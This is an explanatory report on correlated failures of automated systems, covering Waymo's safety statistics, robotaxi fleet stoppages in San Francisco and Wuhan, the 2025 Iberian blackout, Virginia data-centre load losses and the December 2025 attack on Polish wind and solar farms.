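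In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles near a school, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. Waymo says the car was moving at 6 mph when it hit her, and that a human driver could not have stopped as quickly.

The Waymo was well under the 25 mph limit, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit began only 40 feet away. At 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here $17^2-6^2=253$, and at 15 mph the square of the speed is only $15^2=225$.

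A low crash rate is therefore a stronger result than a record of causing no crashes. Waymo's comparison counts every crash in its categories, whoever caused it, so it better measures how well the cars withstand bad drivers.

### Which roads the record covers

The crash data for both Waymo's cars and its human benchmark come from surface streets in cities with little snow, so the comparison is reasonable for those roads but can't be extended to others. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have done badly in some conditions. It still includes the most dangerous drivers, because 52 per cent of speeding-related deaths in 2024 were on urban roads other than interstates, according to NHTSA.

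On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass police cars deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over similar incidents, and had paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets. These withdrawals are good for safety, but they also skew the fleet's mileage toward conditions it can handle. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars' likely safety advantage holds only where they are allowed to operate.

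### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates. In 2024, fatal crashes in the United States involved 55,620 drivers over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.7 drivers per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be in 4.6 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had been in two by the end of June 2026. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a twentieth of the national rate to about one and a half times that rate.

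Waymo cars caused no fatal crashes, but that count is also hard to interpret. If no event occurs in $N$ miles, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ (at 95 per cent confidence), which here is 1.1 per 100 million miles. The national rate in 2024 was 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a driver caused each of those crashes, Waymo has driven slightly too few miles to rule out a rate as high as the national average, which also includes freeways and country roads.

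The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could account for some of the difference, but the lower end of the same kind of interval is still a reduction of 85 per cent. The count could be slightly too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these injuries and can't always get the reports in time.

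These intervals also assume that crashes happen independently. This is reasonable for crashes caused by drunk drivers, who usually hit only one Waymo, but less reasonable for faults in the software that every car shares, such as the error that sent three cars into the same construction zone. Waymo's totals combine many software versions, so a good average over several years gives little assurance about the next update.

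## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

A single weakness in shared software can stop a hundred or more robotaxis on the same evening, whereas a drunk driver usually hits only one. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and apparently in Wuhan in March 2026. On 4 July 2026, dozens of robotaxis stalled in San Francisco again, for somewhat different reasons. Each time, a minority of automated cars disrupted the human drivers around them.

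### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. The car waits at the intersection for the answer.

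According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, answers slowed down, and some cars stayed where they were. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up the return of cars to the depot.

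The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. It reported nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. The first figure comes from Waymo. The company initially refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo then disclosed in its filing of 30 January that, between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 such stops. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

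That leaves at most 63 stops that ended with somebody fetching the car, but the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives "at least 63" in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, about two per car.

Many of the 1,593 stops may have blocked nobody. Waymo points out that the total includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion, and that some of the cars its staff fetched had parked out of the way. The city's count is much lower. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the CPUC on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, identifies 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is almost certainly too low, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports. The true number of obstructions is probably between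 the two counts. Narrowing the range would require Waymo's records of where each car stopped and for how long, which the city doesn't have.

### Why one cautious rule stopped so many cars

Stopping to ask is a sensible policy for a single car. A short wait costs little, and a wrong guess at a dark intersection can cause a crash. In a blackout, the same policy can stop a fleet:

1. Hundreds of cars meet dark signals within a few hours.
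2. They all run the same software, so many of them stop and ask for help.
3. The requests go to one team, which can answer only so many per minute.
4. Cars that are still waiting block the lanes, and the traffic behind them includes more robotaxis.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is plenty if cars need help independently of one another. Suppose each car needs an agent 1 per cent of the time. On average 30 agents are then busy, and the chance that more than 70 cars need one at the same moment is below one in a billion. But failures can be correlated. If a blackout leaves a tenth of the fleet needing help at once, there are only 70 agents for 300 cars.

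A simple queue shows how quickly the wait then grows. The numbers here are illustrative and not Waymo's. Ten agents each take one minute per request, so the team can answer $\mu=10$ requests a minute. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each minute and $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, a car that asks $t$ minutes into the surge waits about

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}-1\right)t$$

minutes. The table shows a surge that lasts half an hour, after which requests fall back to 8 a minute.

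| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the backlog afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Few | Short | None needed |
| 12 | 60 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |

If requests exceed the team's capacity by only 20 per cent, within ten minutes each new request leaves a car stopped for two minutes. The backlog also outlasts the surge, because the team has little spare capacity even on a normal day. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, though cars were also still finishing trips in heavy traffic.

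In a real queue, a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request, which limits the backlog, but it can trap other cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, said that when the first robotaxi in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Remote staff can't get a car moving while the one in front of it is stuck, so they may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult with a system that treats each car separately.

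### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

The blackout increased the demand for emergency services just as the stopped cars got in their way. SFMTA reports that 911 calls were about 40 per cent above average and the fire department's calls were up 58 per cent. The large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to automated cars.

Fire department records list three cases in which a Waymo car interfered with an emergency response. One blocked the road near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in. Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked Grant Avenue while a unit was on its way to a fire. Stopped Waymos also blocked city buses and trams in seven reported incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes.

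The car near the substation was in the way at about 2:20 pm. Waymo dates the surge in requests to 5 pm, so an overloaded help desk probably doesn't explain that case.

Waymo has a separate hotline for emergency workers, but it slowed down too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the fire engine himself, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The city had seen a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline during another emergency brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

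Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, whereas the city documents at least four incidents. Waymo also told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in that proceeding. At the hearing in March, however, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

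### Harm avoided, and human drivers in the same blackout

These reports all count delays but not the crashes that stopping may have prevented. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if none of those crossings ended in a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as one in 2,300 crossings (at 95 per cent confidence), which would be far too high for everyday driving. The cars may also have waited for help at the harder crossings, in which case the easier ones are little evidence of how safe it would have been to drive on. Waymo could in principle simulate the stops with the cars driving on, as it simulated the fatal crashes in Chandler.

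William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without human confirmation. He is probably right about the jams, but the data don't establish whether proceeding would have been safe.

There is no proper comparison with human drivers, because neither Waymo's account nor the city's includes the crashes or blockages that people caused at the same dark intersections, where some probably drove straight through. The city admits that the effect of the stopped cars is hard to separate from that of the outage. Human drivers were certainly stuck in the gridlock too, but they did not all need an answer from the same office before they could move.

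### Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 had stopped, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Some of the cars were on fast roads, and other vehicles ran into them from behind, but police reported no injuries. One passenger spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among lorries and at first couldn't get through to customer service, Information Age reports.

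The police called the cause a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Apollo Go's customer service told local media that the problem was "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz. Another representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The company had still made no formal statement three days later (Cheng, 2026, *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*).

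ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, a "minimal risk" self-check probably stopped the cars. This fallback stops a car when it can no longer confirm that driving is safe. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) suspected a broken communication link. If they are right, a larger help desk would have made no difference, because the cars could not have reached it. They would have needed a way to get off the road without outside help. Stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on an expressway than at a city intersection.

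### The Fourth of July

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to Entrepreneur, and Waymo's cars got stuck in the traffic. NBC News counted at least a dozen stationary Waymos in videos, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 were stuck in one parking area, so the total was higher.

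Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of battery while idling, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Tow trucks had to remove some of them. A car with an empty battery becomes a fixed obstacle, and a jam that lasts for hours can drain many cars on the same night.

In a letter to the state, Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled even before the fireworks began and ended up "bringing traffic to a standstill". *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, though Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. That suggests crowds alone don't stop the fleet, but it doesn't explain what went wrong this time.

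This case is weaker evidence for the mechanism behind the December stoppage. The published accounts don't mention a flood of requests for help or a software fault, and the cars may have failed together just because they had all driven into the same traffic jam.

### Fixes and regulation

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the queue example, halving the requests from 15 to 7.5 a minute prevents the backlog as well as hiring ten more agents would. But the cars then have to judge more dark intersections themselves, and if the new rule makes them too willing to proceed, that error will also affect the whole fleet.

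Waymo also told the city hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by urgency. It declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or when it would increase its capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the hotline's wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said state law requires.

San Francisco can do little on its own, because the state regulates robotaxis. The city has asked the state to make operators write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test those plans in exercises with local agencies, and disclose how many stops occur, where, and how long they last. Lurie wants companies to prove that they can handle major events before they deploy cars there. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. None of its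 headings concerns stops or emergency plans, though the proceeding remains open.

US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often these staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests for help the staff could handle. Markey planned a bill with reporting requirements and standards for remote staff. China may have responded much more strongly. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the country stopped issuing new permits for automated driving on 29 April, four weeks after the Wuhan stoppage.

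## Power grid case reports: Iberia, Virginia and Poland

Waymo's cars stopped together in San Francisco because they all followed the same cautious rule. Power plants, rooftop inverters and data centres also have rules for disconnecting when the grid looks abnormal. In Spain in 2025, and in Virginia in 2024 and again in 2026, such rules disconnected gigawatts of supply or demand within a minute or two. In Poland, attackers broke into the control equipment of at least 30 wind and solar farms in one day but did much less harm.

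### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

Late in the morning of 28 April 2025, Spain's solar and wind output was normal for spring, and the country was exporting about 5 GW, Power Magazine reports. Two oscillations then passed through the grid. The first began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. It was the forced oscillation at 0.63 cycles per second from one malfunctioning solar plant. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. In this slower oscillation, at about 0.2 cycles per second, large areas of the European grid swung against one another.

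French and Spanish operators followed a protocol they had agreed beforehand, and the oscillations died down. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), they switched on extra lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts 11 extra lines.

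The extra lines and the reduced exports also raised the voltage. As explained earlier, a line produces reactive power $bV^2$ and uses up $xI^2$. Suppose one line carries a current $I$ and operators switch on an identical line beside it. Each then carries half the current, so together they produce $2bV^2$, twice as much as before, and use up $2x(I/2)^2=\tfrac12 xI^2$, half as much. Reducing exports also lowers the current, so the lines use up less reactive power.

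Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Even so, by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within limits.

### The last 90 seconds

The table combines the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with details from Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 onwards | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small generators begin to drop out |
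| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
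| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The first 500 MW needed no fault at all. Plants may reduce their output because of a schedule change or a market signal, and Spain set no limit on how fast those with a fixed power factor could do so. Such a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its useful output $P$:

$$Q=P\tan(\arccos \text{pf}),$$

where pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, $Q$ is about $0.2P$. Albustami and Taha therefore estimate that the 500 MW reduction took away about 100 MVAr of absorption over 48 seconds. The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr when they tripped, so that single event removed more absorption in an instant than the whole reduction had. The cascade described earlier followed.

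The three large trips removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding responds to low frequency, but the grid was failing because of high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further. The direct-current link to France was also still in constant-power mode, one of the measures against the oscillations, so it kept exporting power from a grid that was running short until seconds before the blackout.

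Portugal kept to a stricter voltage limit of 420 kV, and no Portuguese generators disconnected until 12:33:18. It still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's.

More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Engineers tried to restart several Spanish regions using power stations within those regions, but this failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and they had to restore power there from neighbouring zones. Uncontrollable solar generation made the small restarted grid islands harder to keep stable, and voice communications failed at some distribution companies and generators.

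### Overvoltage trips at permitted voltages

When the transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European limit of 420 kV and well within Spain's limit of 435 kV.

The relay's measuring point probably explains this. A plant's overvoltage relay often sits on the low-voltage side of its transformer or further inside the plant, while grid operators monitor the high-voltage side. At 417.9 kV, the grid was 4.5 per cent above its nominal voltage. A relay set to trip at 10 per cent above nominal would have tripped then if the transformer's setting put the low-voltage side just over 5 per cent higher than the grid side. Albustami and Taha note that the panel found several disconnections caused by overvoltage at the transformer or inside the plant. In some of those cases, there was no reading at the grid connection.

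Near Badajoz, the last readings before the second trip were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, also below the upper operating limit for Spain's grid. However, the voltage was rising quickly and may have been higher when the plants disconnected. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to that limit, so a plant could follow the rules and still trip as soon as the voltage exceeded it.

The panel found that many protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. A plant that trips because its voltage threshold is too low adds to the cascade in the same way as a compliant plant that trips when the voltage passes its limit, because both stop absorbing reactive power.

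The official classification of grid incidents was also poorly suited to such a fast failure. In Spain the voltage exceeded 110 per cent of its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the classification counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The panel's report, as reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), therefore records no formal high-voltage violation in Spain or Portugal during Europe's first overvoltage blackout. The two oscillations did not violate any of the criteria either.

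### Reactors that people had to switch

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but an operator had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it on. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

Conventional power stations were supposed to provide some of that response. The rules gave each one a reference value for reactive power and expected it to meet that value at least 75 per cent of the time. Several large stations fell short. The rules set no deadline for a station to react, and owners paid no penalty for missing the target. A station could also meet the target over a month but provide little help during the minute when it was needed.

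Operators had fewer of these stations available than they had planned. A unit in Andalusia scheduled for 28 April became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, replaced it overnight but decided, after assessing the grid in the morning, that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Its operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine.

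### Small solar systems

In the minute before the first large trip, 208 MW of small wind and solar generation quickly reduced its output or disconnected, for unknown reasons. Net demand from local distribution grids also rose by about 317 MW. The panel attributes part of that rise to rooftop solar systems tripping on overvoltage. Another part probably came from ordinary consumption, which increases with voltage.

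Together these come to 525 MW. Adding the three large trips gives the 2.5 GW that ENTSO-E counts as lost before the Spanish and Portuguese grids separated from the rest of Europe's. About a fifth of the loss therefore came from equipment that grid operators could barely monitor.

The records of rooftop systems tripping, described earlier, come from only two inverter manufacturers. They are good evidence that the inverters tripped at a shared threshold, because random faults would not follow the rising voltage. They are much weaker evidence of how much rooftop generation tripped overall, since other manufacturers' inverters may have had different settings. The households had done nothing unusual, and few would have known that their inverters had such a threshold.

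Records were missing for larger plants too. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some units tripped, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to put all the events in order. No one can therefore fully divide the lost power between plants that followed the rules and plants that broke them.

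### Who was responsible

The panel found no single root cause. According to Power Magazine's summary, no factor alone would have caused the collapse. But the companies involved have blamed one another and the regulator ever since.

Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the operator "did not fail". According to El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026), she said there would have been no blackout if the companies required to control voltage had done so. She added that Spain's grid had run up to 300 times before with an equivalent number of power stations scheduled for voltage control.

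The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation and had failed to correct a known weakness in voltage control despite several earlier warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

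Both claims can be true. If a collapse needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it, so each side can point to something the other could have done differently. In the panel's simulations, extra reactive power margin prevented the cascade. That margin could have come from generators meeting their targets or from the operator scheduling more generators.

Corredor's figure of 300 is limited reassurance, because even if nothing goes wrong on 300 days, the daily risk could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or three or four blackouts a year. The days also differed in other ways, such as the mix of generation and the voltage at noon.

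The two sides also disagree with the regulator, the CNMC, about who should have caught the generators' failures. Corredor says that checking and punishing the generators was the regulator's job, and that the regulator had known since 2020 that the voltage control procedure was out of date. Rocío Prieto, the CNMC's director of energy, replies that her agency investigates after the fact and that Red Eléctrica should have reported the failures to it. The new procedure, which lets renewable plants control voltage and penalises those that don't comply, was approved in July 2025, almost three months after the blackout.

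No major study of the blackout is fully independent of the parties to this dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists a Red Eléctrica representative as a member of the panel, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it. Two of the generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

The CNMC began opening formal proceedings in April 2026 and had opened 66 by mid-May. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, notes that the regulator does not treat them as findings on the cause of the blackout. Some of the proceedings concern conduct on other days. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that in December the CNMC was preparing its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum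 of €600,000. The oil company Repsol alone had said it would claim €175 million for its losses, nearly 300 times that maximum. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts only three proceedings for very serious infringements, including cases against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

### Data centres in Virginia

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV transmission line in northern Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid standards, explains why in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

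The line's protection worked correctly. It cut the current within 42 milliseconds, then tried to restore the line in case the fault had cleared, as many do. This fault had not cleared, and the line's controls made three attempts at each end, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault briefly reduced the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through voltage dips. In some, batteries supplied the load briefly and returned it to the grid when the voltage recovered. In others, a flywheel and a diesel engine took over, and the load stayed off the grid until somebody switched it back by hand. Many data centres also had a counter that typically moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody intervened.

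The first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of data centre load disconnected at once and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated reclosing attempts and the data centres' counters, which tally voltage dips.

Both policies make sense separately. Restoring a line automatically avoids long outages after temporary faults, and three dips in a minute suggest that a fourth may follow. The policies caused the problem in combination, and a small change to either would have prevented most of it. The six dips came in pairs. If the automatic restoration had left more than a minute between pairs, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and counters with the typical setting would not have triggered.

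Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing a power station, so the frequency rose, reaching 60.047 cycles per second before returning to 60 in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 107 per cent of nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. NERC saw no serious danger that evening, but pointed out that planners had prepared for large losses of generation and not for losses of demand on this scale. In the N-1 test, the fault would have counted as the loss of one line.

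### A larger loss two years later

The same area lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line out of service in northern Virginia, and data-centre demand fell by about 3,800 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, calls this the largest such event it has experienced.

This time the loss came in two waves. About 2,970 MW of demand disconnected after the fault. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two waves add up to slightly more than the overall fall in demand that PJM measured, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, under the limit of 30.

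As in the Iberian cascade, equipment in the second wave disconnected because of high voltage and pushed the voltage higher. In Virginia the equipment belonged to consumers, and the disconnections stopped by themselves. They may not stop next time, because the amount of equipment set to disconnect at high voltage is growing quickly.

Data-centre operators have had little reason to notice the problem. As far as they could tell, the backup system worked, and, as Power Magazine points out, the effects on the grid don't appear as a fault in a data centre's own records.

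### Ride-through requirements

Ride-through requirements are meant to keep equipment connected in brief disturbances, but they can fall short in several ways.

| Equipment | Requirement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large generators in Spain | Stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV | Almost no margin above the permitted grid voltage, and some settings broke the rule |
| Small solar systems in Europe | The panel recommends requiring them to ride through high voltage | Rooftop systems in Spain tripped as the voltage rose |
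| Large solar, wind and battery plants in North America | Stay connected for 1 second above 110 per cent of nominal voltage, among other conditions | The rule applies on the grid side of the transformer, but the relay may measure on the other side |
| Data centres in the United States | No mandatory NERC standard yet | Owners choose settings that protect their own equipment |

PRC-029, the North American rule for solar, wind and battery plants, requires a plant to stay connected while conditions on the grid side are within a set range. Albustami and colleagues point out that a plant's relay can reach its trip setting while the grid side is still within that range. This looks very similar to what happened near Granada. A regulator who checks only whether the relay has the correct setting would miss this problem.

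Checking settings is hard, as Australia found with its rooftop inverters. The Iberian panel recommends that operators verify settings and also investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days. Investigating disconnections is probably more useful, because an actual trip tests the relay, the transformer and the setting together. But it depends on recordings, which many Spanish plants did not have.

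Rules for data centres are only now emerging. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first Virginia event, and published a paper on their risks in July 2025. It then issued a formal recommendation to the industry, which Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* summarises. In January 2026, PJM members also heard about NERC's (2026) review of similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines.

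On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards because voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty. The 3,800 MW loss happened six days later. NERC must submit the first standards by 31 December 2026, but they won't include minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects those in 2027. Solar and wind plants went through a similar sequence. Their inverters also disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM first responded with voluntary guidance in 2019.

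A ride-through rule will expose a data centre's computers and cooling to voltage dips, unless its batteries can carry the load during a dip and return it to the grid straight afterwards. Many sites already have batteries that can. NERC describes battery systems that return the load within moments of a dip, so sites with these systems would mainly need to change the counter.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

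On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The distribution companies lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The national grid operator saw no effect on stability, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams.

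The attackers had enough access to threaten power generation. CERT Polska reports that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid "during the period in question". That conclusion applies to a cold period with snowstorms, when solar panels produce little. The same farms could supply a much larger share of demand at noon in May.

Losing communication can also cause problems later, because a farm that cannot receive commands keeps following its last settings even if grid conditions change. If the voltage had risen quickly that day, operators could not have instructed these farms to help control it. Poor visibility of small generators was one of the weaknesses in Spain, and the attackers in Poland deliberately created a similar condition.

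On the same day, attackers tried to destroy data at a manufacturing company and at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt at the heat plant. CERT Polska describes all these attacks as purely destructive and concludes that one attacker was behind them. Security researchers disagree about which group was responsible. The answer matters for diplomacy and for predicting the next target, but the grid would have needed the same defences whichever group it was.

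CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, revealed another attack in December, on a smaller plant that produces electricity and supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, but operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat. The campaign therefore did interrupt some electricity generation, though nobody outside the investigation knew this for seven months. One contributing cause was a misconfiguration that CERT Polska's surveys found to be common in Poland, so other sites may have been vulnerable to the same attack.

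### Why the accident did more harm than the attack

| Event | Agents involved | Power lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rule-abiding and misconfigured generators | 2.5 GW of supply before separation | Total blackout for up to 16 hours |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Data centres with no ride-through rule to follow | 1.5 GW of demand | Voltage briefly 7 per cent above nominal |
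| Virginia, July 2026 | The same type of data centre | 3.8 GW of demand | Balance restored in nine minutes |
| Poland, December 2025 | Farms and plants under attack | None at the farms, one turbine elsewhere | No effect on grid stability |

The amount of power lost does not explain these results by itself. Virginia lost 3.8 GW in 2026, about 50 per cent more than the 2.5 GW Spain lost before its grid separated. Relative size explains some of the difference, since Virginia's loss was under 4 per cent of PJM's demand and Spain's was nearly 7 per cent of Iberian production.

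Whether the disturbance grew explains more. In Spain the large trips increased from 355 to 727 to 928 MW, because the voltage was already close to the level at which the next plants would disconnect. In Virginia the second wave was just over a third the size of the first, and no more followed. In Poland the farms' output did not change, so neighbouring plants had nothing to react to.

The attackers also affected fewer plants than the Spanish rules did. Breaking into 30 farms takes work at each one, even when much of it is automated. Spain's rules on fixed power factor applied to renewable plants across the country, and hundreds of megawatts of generation stopped absorbing reactive power together without any break-in.

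One attack on one winter day is weak evidence that attacks are generally milder than accidents. The Iberian blackout was also Europe's worst in over 20 years, so comparing it with an ordinary sample of attacks would be unfair even if such a sample existed. An attacker might have needed to do very little to cause a blackout on a day like 28 April 2025, when the first large trip in Spain was only 355 MW, on top of reductions already under way.

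A wrong setting is present every day, including the rare days when the grid has little safety margin. An attacker normally has to choose when to strike, but one with lasting access can wait for such a day. At the larger Polish heat plant, CERT Polska found signs of intrusion from March 2025, nine months before the attack, though it could not fully confirm that the same attacker was responsible.
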